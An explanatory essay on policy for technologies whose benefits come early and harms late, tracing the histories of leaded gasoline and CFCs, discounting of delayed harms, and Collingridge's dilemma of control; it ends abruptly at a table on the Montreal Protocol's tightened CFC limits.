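# Policy choices for technologies whose benefits come early and whose harms come late

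## What does it mean for benefits to come early and harms late?

A technology has early benefits and late harms when its users gain from it at once, but the damage it does appears, or becomes recognisable, only years or decades later. Examples include leaded gasoline, antibiotics and the refrigerants called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The timing is a problem for policy because the people deciding whether to allow such a technology can already see its benefits, and by the time the damage is clear, an economy may depend on the technology.

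The American engineer Thomas Midgley Jr. (1889–1944) developed two of the three. At General Motors in 1921, he found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", the small mistimed explosions that plagued early cars. Some years later he developed Freon 12, the first CFC, to replace refrigerants that were poisonous, flammable or explosive. *The life and legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr* (Edelmann, 2016) describes how he tried to show that both were safe by exposing himself to them. In 1924 he poured tetraethyl lead over his hands in front of reporters and breathed its vapour for a minute. In 1930 he inhaled a lungful of Freon and blew out a candle with it. The lead demonstration was dishonest, since Midgley had written privately about his own lead poisoning the year before (CNN, 2024). Freon was safe to breathe, and that demonstration was honest. But neither demonstration could have revealed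 the most important harm, which took decades to develop and occurred elsewhere. The American Chemical Society gave Midgley its highest award in 1941, and he died thirty years before two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

Leaded gasoline and CFCs had much the same timing, but people knew much more about the dangers of lead at the start. Everyone involved knew that lead was a poison, and the dispute was over whether the small amounts in exhaust would hurt anyone. Nobody in 1930 had a reason to worry about what CFCs would do to the upper atmosphere.

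### Delay, uncertainty, harm to others and irreversibility

A technology's time profile is the schedule of its benefits and harms, year by year. Delayed harms also tend to involve uncertainty, externalities and irreversibility, and people often shift among the four problems when they argue about such harms. Delay is the gap between the decision and the damage. Uncertainty means not knowing whether the damage will come, or how bad it will be. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Irreversibility means that nobody can undo the damage, or stop using the technology, without unacceptable expense or harm.

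Delay, uncertainty, externality and irreversibility can each occur without the others. A loan due in a single payment ten years from now involves only delay, because the contract fixes the sum, the borrower pays it, and the lender will accept the money early. Someone trying an unfamiliar restaurant faces uncertainty, but only for about an hour and at their own expense, and they can eat elsewhere next time. Loud music at midnight is an externality, but the neighbours notice it at once and the disturbance ends when the music does. Melting down a silver heirloom for the metal is irreversible, but the owner knows exactly what will be lost and bears the loss alone and immediately.

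Uncertainty and externalities need different remedies. Research can reduce uncertainty, but it does not remove an externality. A tax can make a polluter pay for harm to others, provided someone can estimate the harm in time to set the tax.

The response to a cholera outbreak in 1854 shows how much delay alone adds to the difficulty of acting on a hazard. That September, cholera was killing hundreds of people around Broad Street in London, and the physician John Snow recommended taking the handle off the local water pump. The authorities removed it the next day, although most experts rejected his view that contaminated water was to blame and the bacterium would not be identified for another thirty years. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of hazards, presents this as a good example of precaution and argues that the same approach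 to asbestos would have averted much of the tragedy it caused.

That is probably right about asbestos, but the comparison with cholera makes precaution look easier than it is. Cholera strikes within hours of exposure. If Snow had been wrong, removing the pump handle would have annoyed some residents, and the parish could have put it back. A government that banned asbestos around 1900 would have deprived builders of a useful material and then waited decades for health statistics to show that the ban was right.

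### Why the damage comes late

Part of the explanation is latency, the time between exposure to a cause and the first detectable damage. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. Western Europe could still expect about 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers over the following 35 years from past exposure, according to a European Environment Agency report. Latency hides the damage while exposure continues and guarantees that more will appear after exposure stops. The preface to the same report describes decades-long "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences for both asbestos and CFCs.

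Some harms are late because they depend on a stock that builds up slowly. Suppose that a technology emits a quantity E of some pollutant every year and that natural processes remove a fraction d of whatever has accumulated. After t years the stock is

S = (E/d)(1 − (1 − d)^t)

and it creeps up towards a ceiling of E/d. If nature removes 1% a year, the stock after ten years of steady emissions is under a tenth of its eventual level, and after fifty years it is about 40%. A regulator who looks for damage in the first decade is therefore looking at a small sample of what the same emissions will do later. The arithmetic is just as slow in the other direction: once emissions stop altogether, the stock needs 69 years to fall by half. This is roughly why the ozone layer, decades after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, still needs about four more decades to heal fully, by CNN's account.

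Thresholds can delay harm and make it more abrupt when it comes. A lake can take in acid rain for years with little change in its chemistry, because minerals in the water and the surrounding soil neutralise the acid. When the minerals run out, the water turns acid quickly and the fish die. Monitoring the fish in the preceding years would have given no warning. An observer can extrapolate from small early effects when a stock grows smoothly and the damage rises smoothly with it, but when there is a threshold, there may be no early effects to extrapolate from.

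The last reason is social. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that many effects of a technology arise only as firms deploy it, scale it up and embed it in economic life. The Freon in one refrigerator has no measurable effect on the ozone layer. Scaling up also creates lock-in, the dependence of firms, users or infrastructure on a technology that makes it costly to abandon. By 1950, on Edelmann's figures, more than 90% of American urban homes had a refrigerator cooled with CFCs. Invention & Technology's *Thomas Midgley And The Law Of Unintended Consequences* even credits Midgley with the modern American Southwest, since only the hardiest people braved the Arizona desert before Freon made air conditioning common. Growing dependence delays the response to the damage, though not the damage itself, and increases the number of people exposed in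 the meantime.

### What discounting does to a late harm

Economists compare costs at different dates by discounting, which converts a future sum into its present value:

PV = H/(1 + r)^t

Here H is the harm in money, t is the number of years until it happens and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the calculation reduces future costs and benefits. One way to read the result is as the amount that someone would have to invest today, at a return of r, in order to have H when the bill arrives. For a harm of $1 million the formula gives:

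| Years until the harm | at 7% | at 3% | at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $508,000 | $744,000 | $820,000 |
| 50 | $34,000 | $228,000 | $372,000 |
| 100 | $1,200 | $52,000 | $138,000 |

Official guidance has used discount rates from 2% to 7%. The choice of rate within that range makes a modest difference to the present value of a harm ten years away, but changes it by a factor of eleven when the harm is fifty years away. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of $100,000 today and a certain harm of $1 million in fifty years. The same technology comfortably passes a cost-benefit test at 7% and fails at 3%, with the break-even rate at about 4.7%.

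The formula also separates delay from uncertainty and externality. If the harm has only a probability p of happening, and the firm making the decision will bear only a share s of it, then the firm has reason to care only about s × p × H/(1 + r)^t. With a one-in-ten chance, a one-fifth share and a rate of 7%, the million dollars in fifty years shrinks to $679. Delay divides the sum by about 29, the low probability by ten and the small share by five. If the firm had to bear the whole cost, the figure would be five times as large. The formula has no term for irreversibility. A simple present-value calculation treats the decision as if it were made once, with no chance to learn and change course, so it leaves out the value of being able to stop later.

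With prevention, the costs come early and the benefits late. Spending $100,000 today to avert the same million-dollar harm is worthwhile at a discount rate of 2% or 3%, but not at 7%. A high discount rate thus favours hazardous technologies and counts against measures to guard against them. The costs and benefits of prevention also differ politically, whatever the discount rate. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of preventive action are usually tangible, clearly allocated and short-term, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and spread over more people. For example, a factory owner who has to install a new filter knows its price, but the people it will spare an illness in thirty years don't know that they will benefit.

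### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this timing as a general problem. To avoid a technology's bad consequences, a society has to know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that it can seldom do both at once. Early on, the technology is easy to control, but too little is known about its consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

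Collingridge put more weight on correcting mistakes than on forecasting them, although readers often take his dilemma as a call for better forecasting. He argued that if big mistakes are hard to foresee, a society should prefer technologies that it can correct cheaply once a mistake comes to light, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment before it sets in, and choosing designs whose performance suffers little from errors. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that relies on a few very large, specialised plants.

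It is debatable how well the dilemma fits the record. It explains CFCs well, since knowledge of their harm came late. It fits asbestos much less well, because the warning came in 1898, long before the material was everywhere, and its use continued for another century. The preface to the European Environment Agency's volume concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in its case histories than a lack of trusted information. If so, better knowledge would not have been enough, and getting governments to act on what they know is the harder problem.

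### Plans that do not survive

One natural answer to the dilemma is to allow the technology now and promise to withdraw it if harm shows up. The promise is weak because of what economists call time inconsistency, where a plan that is best today will no longer look best to the same decision-maker when the time comes to carry it out.

Suppose that a government gives double weight to any cost that falls within its current term. It plans a ban for ten years from now that will cost 100 and prevent harm worth 150, both valued at the date of the ban. Today both figures lie in the future, so neither gets double weight and the ban is clearly worth having. Ten years later, the cost falls in the current term and counts as 200, while the benefit is still far off and counts as 150, so the government drops the plan even though it has learned nothing new. Discounting at a constant rate would not have caused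 this reversal, because it shrinks both figures by the same factor whatever the date of the calculation. The reversal comes from the extra weight on the present, which is a serious problem for policies against late harms because the cost of stopping always comes before the benefit.

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that makes it difficult or impossible to abandon a chosen policy later. A mild example is a law under which permission to sell a product lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it, so whoever wants to keep the product on sale has to win a vote. The drawback is that a rule strong enough to bind a weak-willed successor will also bind one who has good new evidence that the rule was a mistake.

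Reversibility is the degree to which people can stop using a technology and undo its effects. Analysts can measure it by how long both take, how much they cost and what remains afterwards. Countries were able to stop using leaded gasoline in cars, but very slowly. Algeria, the last to sell it, stopped in 2021. But the lead that settled in soil and dust is still there, and so are its effects on the children who took it in.

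### The "Late lessons" reports and their choice of cases

Much of what people say about early warnings and late action goes back to two large collections from the European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body. The first, published in 2001, has fourteen case studies, including CFCs, asbestos and antibiotics used as growth promoters in farm animals. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded gasoline, mercury, tobacco smoke and many others. Each case study in the first volume had to cover when the first credible warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what lessons follow.

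The editors explained that for the 2001 volume they chose well-known hazards whose effects science had by then established, so every case is a false negative, a hazard that governments once treated as harmless. They also invited industry representatives to submit false positives, cases where a precautionary measure had proved needless, but found no suitable examples. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole. For the second volume, the editor and editorial team chose the topics with an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health.

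Choosing cases by their outcomes can lead to wrong conclusions. In *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) took three highly regarded studies that had chosen cases this way and tested their arguments on cases selected without regard to outcome. The conclusions changed in all three. By the same reasoning, fourteen disasters with ignored warnings cannot show how often such warnings turn out to be right. Estimating that would also require the warnings that came to nothing.

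In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 alleged regulatory false positives and accepted four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. They concluded that the fear of false positives is misplaced, but their count depends heavily on their definition. A case qualified only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. About a third of the 88 were fairly excluded because the risk was real, but another third were excluded because the evidence was still uncertain or in dispute.

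Late harms make that second requirement very hard to meet. Mobile phones were classed as undecided largely because nobody had enough data on more than ten years of use. When a disease takes decades to appear, it takes decades to show that an alarm about it was false, and until then the study doesn't count the alarm as false. Hansen and Tickner also excluded alarms that led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. That makes sense for a study of over-regulation, but those cases are needed to judge how reliable early warnings are.

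The two volumes are still good evidence of how long a warning went unheeded, who knew what at the time, and how a hazard became entrenched. But they cannot be used to estimate how often alarming technologies turn out to be harmless. The cases of leaded gasoline, CFCs and antibiotics cannot be used for this either, because they are famous for how they turned out.

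## Why did leaded gasoline spread after experts warned against it in 1925?

Lead was added to gasoline to stop engine knock. An engine gets more work from each gallon if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark, but higher compression caused knock with the ordinary gasoline of the 1920s. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, explained in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) on leaded gasoline that cars captured only about 5% of the energy in their fuel. His laboratory discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead prevented knock. Only a few grams per gallon were needed, and a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, began selling the treated fuel on 1 February 1923.

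General Motors knew that alcohol also stopped engine knock. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) describes how Midgley drove a high-compression car to an engineers' meeting in October 1921 on a blend containing 30% alcohol. He praised the fuel there but put the cost of making alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon. The lead needed to treat a gallon of gasoline cost about a penny. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley estimated in 1923 that lead could win a fifth of the gasoline market and earn about $36 million a year.

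In April 1925 Midgley falsely told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to prevent engine knock. A Commerce Department report printed the following month noted that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. It is less clear whether alcohol could have replaced lead at a tolerable price. A blend needed 10–20% alcohol to match lead, so treating the 15 billion gallons of gasoline that Americans were then expected to burn each year would have taken at least 1.5 billion gallons of alcohol. Ford reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce, a small fraction of Midgley's figure. No public inquiry tried to settle the question.

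### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that five of the 49 people in the unit died within days and 35 others suffered severe neurological symptoms. Workers had already died at plants in Dayton and Deepwater, though historians disagree on how many. New York City banned leaded gasoline for more than three years, and several other cities and states imposed shorter bans.

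The day after the last Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines reported that its animal experiments had found little danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the contract let the Ethyl Corporation, General Motors' joint venture with Standard Oil, approve the report before publication. The findings did not calm the critics. Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May.

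The deaths showed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it. The companies could admit this and start fixing it with ventilation and closed equipment. But the deaths didn't settle whether the fuel was dangerous, because it contained only about one part tetraethyl lead in 1,300. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, was worried about the exhaust. He predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. Histories often place this forecast at the conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates it to a speech a month earlier.

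The 1925 conference lasted one day and did not examine the alternatives. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof, not fear, could justify giving it up. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American gasoline contained lead, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of it over the country every year, and he wanted supporters of leaded gasoline to show first that this was harmless.

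No federal agency had the power to make companies heed the warnings. The Surgeon General told the 1925 conference that he had no jurisdiction over a substance like leaded gasoline, even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, pointed out that the law would have been different if gasoline had been a food.

### Why 27 months without poisonings looked like proof

The industry's most persuasive evidence was the apparent lack of harm from leaded gasoline during its 27 months on sale. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department had written to the health officers of 13 cities, and the 11 who answered knew of no illness from its use. In Detroit, health officials interviewed 170 people who had handled the fuel or the concentrated fluid for an average of 11 months and found no lasting harm.

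Hayhurst argued, plausibly, that if the exhaust was dangerous, a few of the people who are unusually sensitive to lead should already have fallen ill. He admitted that people might not have been exposed long enough for a slow buildup of lead to show. He did not tell the conference that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which Rosner and Markowitz later discovered.

But the absence of reported cases is evidence of safety only if people would have noticed and reported the harm. Henderson doubted that one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case of lead poisoning from inhalation. He had seen hatters in Danbury, Connecticut, whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water, yet their doctors had not recognised mercury poisoning. Nobody had looked for subtler damage, such as a slight loss of intelligence in children, and no parent or family doctor could have noticed it in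 a single child.

Exposure had also barely begun. Ethyl had sold about 300 million gallons in the 27 months, an amount the whole country would burn in a week at the rate of consumption used in Aub's estimate. The record would therefore have looked much the same whether leaded gasoline was harmless or the disaster that Henderson predicted was just beginning.

### The seven-month study of 252 men

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of seven experts and to have an answer by January if possible. The committee chose to study people who had already used the fuel in Ohio, since a new experiment would have had only a few months to run. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) gives the design and the results. The investigators examined 252 men in five groups:

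| Group | Men | Lead in their excreta |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | Small amounts |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | Practically the same |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | Slightly more |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | More again |
| Workers in plants with heavy lead dust | 61 | Far more |

The doctors examined the men without knowing which group each belonged to. The fifth group, men from the dusty plants, served to check that the doctors' methods could detect lead poisoning. The doctors found clear symptoms in that group and none among the drivers and garage workers.

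The study was careful for its time, but every subject was an adult man and the typical exposure was about two years. It also lacked good comparison groups for measuring what leaded fuel did to everyone in a city, which was the most important question. The drivers who used ordinary gasoline worked in Dayton, where leaded gasoline had been on sale longer than anywhere else, so they had been breathing other people's exhaust. Comparing them with drivers who used leaded fuel could therefore show only whether filling one's own car with it added much lead to the body.

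The committee reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that suitable regulations controlled its sale and use. Sales resumed that year. The committee had also written that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and that widespread use might create quite different conditions. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. One member, Charles-Edward Winslow, recommended continuing the search for other antiknock compounds, but the final report omitted his recommendation.

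The Public Health Service never set up the research programme the committee had requested. Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues took up the request with industry money. *A Study of the Health Hazards* (1928), their report on leaded gasoline, argued that industry should pay instead of the public because there was no sign of immediate danger. For about 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on tetraethyl lead. The 1926 decision was thus a conditional approval in spirit, but it required no independent party to collect the evidence and set no date for reviewing it.

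Leaded gasoline meanwhile became hard to replace. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop disparaging leaded fuel, on the ground that it was "entirely safe". By 1937 at least 70% of American gasoline contained lead.

### Kehoe's argument and how it failed

Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who led this research, was also Ethyl's medical director. At the 1925 conference, he had promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone demonstrated an actual danger to the public. For the next four decades, he was the leading authority on whether leaded gasoline posed such a danger.

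Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the human body, that the body excretes about as much as it takes in, and that lead is harmless below a threshold. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children, and maintained that the public was far below it. His evidence that lead occurs naturally in the body was that he found it in everyone he tested, including workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead. Critics objected that these men breathed the same air as those who did, and Kehoe eventually accepted this. He then tested people in a farming village outside Mexico City, far from traffic and industry, and found lead in them as well.

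Robert Kehoe took the lead levels he found in Mexican villagers to be natural, but the villagers' utensils also contained lead. People had mined, smelted and cooked with the metal for thousands of years, so he could not have learned the natural level from any living population.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while trying to measure the age of the Earth. His method depended on measuring tiny quantities of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating the samples. After building a laboratory clean enough to exclude it, he realised that earlier scientists had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones. In 1965 he published an estimate that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publication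 so that its conclusions could be "faced and demolished".

Patterson and two colleagues then measured lead in dated layers of Greenland snow and ice (Murozumi, Chow and Patterson, 1969, *Chemical concentrations of pollutant lead aerosols*). The concentration had risen at least 200-fold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940. This refuted the claim that modern exposure was natural, but did not show that it was harmful.

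Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, supplied much of that missing evidence. A blood test mainly reflects recent exposure, so he measured lead in children's milk teeth, which store it for years. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues, 1979) drew on teeth from 2,335 first- and second-graders in two towns near Boston. None had a diagnosis of lead poisoning. His team tested 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low. After adjusting for differences such as the mother's intelligence and education, they found that the high-lead children scored about 4.5 IQ points lower. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, had also rated over 2,000 of the children, and the share they rated distractible or disorganised rose steadily with tooth lead.

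Needleman's comparison of 58 children with 100 others was modest evidence, and critics attacked his selection of subjects and his statistics. A university hearing cleared him of misconduct in 1992, but later research is better evidence of whether he was right. *Low-level environmental lead exposure and children's intellectual function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children whom seven studies had followed from early life. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL was associated with a loss of about four IQ points, and a further increase to 20 µg/dL with a loss of about two more. Much of the damage therefore occurs far below Kehoe's threshold, and each additional microgram does more harm at low levels than at higher ones.

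### What the converters did and what the health evidence did

The American phase-down began before Needleman's study. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and carmakers chose to meet this requirement with catalytic converters, which lead ruins by coating the metal inside. General Motors had sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962 and now wanted unleaded fuel. In 1973, to protect the converters, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered larger filling stations to offer unleaded fuel from July 1974, in time for the first cars with converters.

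The EPA was also pursuing a separate, health-based rule to reduce the lead in all gasoline. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, a first-hand account of the February 1972 proposal, describes how hard it was to find scientists willing to support the rule publicly. Few published studies backed the rule, and the agency relied largely on signs that blood lead above 40 µg/dL disrupted the production of haem, a component of red blood cells.

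Ethyl challenged the EPA's final rule in court. The law let the agency restrict an additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the company argued that the phrase required proof of actual harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court disagreed, five to four. It held that a significant risk was enough, and that the agency could infer that risk from incomplete and conflicting evidence. This was close to the standard that Aub and Henderson had wanted in 1925, but according to Kovarik, none of the lawyers in the 1970s lawsuits had heard of the earlier controversy.

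Catalytic converters probably caused most of the decline in leaded gasoline in the 1970s. Every new car that needed unleaded fuel reduced demand for lead, regardless of what people believed about its effects on children's brains. The decline also provided some of the best health evidence. Annest, Pirkle and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological trend in blood lead levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that Americans' average blood lead had fallen by 37% in four years, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL, closely tracking the fall in lead used in gasoline. Kehoe had taught that most lead in the body came from food and drink, but a drop this large was hard to reconcile with gasoline contributing little.

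From then on, health evidence determined how quickly lead was phased out. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits, but in 1982 the EPA tightened them. In 1985 it lowered the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5 in July and 0.1 the following January. Without these rules, leaded gasoline with roughly the old lead content could have stayed on sale until the last cars without catalytic converters wore out.

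West Germany cut the lead in its gasoline to 0.15 grams a litre in 1976, about a decade before catalytic converters became common there. A government could therefore make deep cuts without converters, but Germany eliminated lead only after they arrived.

Even without the benefits to children's health, motorists' savings would have exceeded the cost of the EPA's 1985 rule on leaded gasoline. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the agency's analysis of the rule, put refiners' extra cost for 1986 at about $0.6 billion. The benefits to children that could be quantified came to roughly the same amount. Motorists would save $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel, since leaded gasoline corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs. Lower blood pressure in adults would have added nearly $6 billion, but that evidence was new and the agency did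 not base its decision on it.

Trading lead rights made the cuts cheaper. From 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the right to use the rest. Under a limit of 1.1 grams a gallon, a refinery that made 100 million gallons with 0.9 grams in each could sell the right to put 20 tonnes of lead in someone else's gasoline. From 1985, refineries could also bank these rights and use them until the end of 1987, which rewarded those that cut early and gave others time to install equipment. The EPA expected banking to save refiners over $200 million. Some of the sellers were firms that diluted leaded gasoline with alcohol, the additive that General Motors had passed over in the 1920s.

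Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. By then it made up less than 1% of sales.

### How much damage did it do?

Average blood lead among Americans aged 1 to 74 fell from 12.8 µg/dL in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990, according to *The decline in blood lead levels in the United States* (Pirkle, Brody and colleagues, 1994). Removing lead from gasoline was a major reason, though manufacturers had also stopped soldering food cans with lead. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 systematic review, treats the link between gasoline lead and blood lead as a worldwide pattern.

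*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the total harm in the United States. It estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person. People born in the late 1960s had lost nearly six on average.

Studies in several countries have found that lead at these levels lowers children's IQ, even after adjustment for family background, so the effect is well established. The total of 824 million IQ points lost is much less certain than its precision suggests. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the exposure of earlier generations had to be inferred from gasoline consumption. The total also covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, and assumes that a loss measured in childhood lasts for life. An error of a third in either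 direction would not be surprising, but the loss would still be hundreds of millions of points.

Estimates for other kinds of damage are weaker. *The lead-crime hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) pooled 24 studies, found that journals had favoured large effects, and concluded that falling lead exposure might explain 7–28% of the drop in American homicides, far less than some popular accounts claim. The United Nations Environment Programme says the global phase-out prevents 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.4 trillion a year. Those figures extrapolate a few national estimates, mostly American, to the whole world, and are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

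Sales of leaded gasoline for cars ended worldwide in July 2021, but small piston-engined aircraft still burn it in 2026. The standard aviation grade contains up to about two grams of lead a gallon, twenty times the American limit for car gasoline in 1986. These aircraft produced about 70% of the lead entering American air in 2017, and in 2023 the EPA formally found that their emissions endanger public health. The Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded substitute for almost all of them in 2022, but disputes over its compatibility with some aircraft have slowed its adoption. A 2024 law requires American airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an unleaded fuel that meets an industry standard and suits nearly all these aircraft.

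## Why were CFCs phased out within a generation?

Leaded gasoline stayed on sale somewhere in the world for 96 years after Henderson's warning, but CFCs were phased out much faster. Two chemists published a warning about CFCs in 1974, governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990, and industrialised countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty behind the phase-out, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, was unusually well designed, but CFCs were also easier to give up than most entrenched technologies, so it is hard to say how much of the speed was due to the treaty.

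### A hypothesis and an aerosol ban

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and found roughly as much as industry had ever released, which meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere was breaking them down. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the molecules eventually went. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone when they argued, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

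DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. Kehoe had made a similar promise about lead in 1925. This time, though, the manufacturers did not control the research. Congress directed NASA to study the upper atmosphere, and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence every few years.

Aerosol sprays accounted for about half of American CFC use. Many shoppers stopped buying them, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. The ban cost little because hydrocarbon propellants and pump sprays were cheaper. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community adopted only a 30% cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity.

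The ban dealt with the uses that had cheap alternatives. Refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning did not, and their growth brought world production of the two main CFCs back to about its 1974 peak by 1987. The EPA suggested wider limits in 1980, but the Reagan administration did not pursue them, and DuPont wound down its search for substitutes. The science also seemed to be getting less alarming, as the National Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984.

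### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was thinning every spring. Compressed to ground-level pressure, the October ozone overhead would once have formed a layer about three millimetres thick, but by 1984 it would have formed a layer of only about two. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. None of the models behind the falling estimates had predicted a loss like this.

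The models did not include the effect of clouds. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in another reaction and can react with ozone again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Normally most of the chlorine is held in harmless compounds. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the harmless compounds into forms that break apart easily in sunlight. When the sun returns in spring, ozone levels collapse.

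Research flights in August and September 1987 confirmed chlorine's role in the ozone hole, but NASA announced the results two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. The hole's influence on the signing is therefore disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators set it aside because nobody could yet explain it. His colleague Robert Reinstein, in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), remembers it as one of the big events affecting the talks. Both could be right, since the hole could have frightened ministers and voters even if it played no part in the formal arguments.

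The ozone hole's effect on the later phase-out is clearer. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. DuPont announced nine days later that it would stop making CFCs.

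### Why the damage outlasts the emissions

CFCs are a stock pollutant of the kind described earlier, and they leave the atmosphere very slowly. CFC-11, used mainly to blow foam, lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere on average. CFC-12, Midgley's Freon, lasts about 100, so only about 1% of it is lost each year. Emissions also haven't stopped entirely, because old refrigerators and insulation still leak the CFCs inside them.

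Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. They have since fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole formed, according to the World Meteorological Organization in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

### How the treaty worked

The negotiators first had to decide what to limit. The United States wanted to limit each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, while the European Community wanted to limit only production. Reinstein explains that Europe exported about 40% of the CFCs it made, so European firms could have met a production cap by exporting less while keeping their home customers fully supplied. Importing countries would have faced most of the shortage.

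Over dinner and beer, a negotiator and his European counterpart agreed that the Montreal Protocol should control both production and consumption of CFCs. Neither had permission to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it, and each then promised to take the idea home. The compromise also let companies pool their production allowances across borders, so they could close plants one at a time. This was cheaper than running every plant at half speed, because a chemical plant runs badly below about 70% of capacity.

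The cuts agreed in 1987 were modest. Governments later tightened them twice:

| Agreement | CFC limits for industrialised countries, relative to 1986 |
|---|---|
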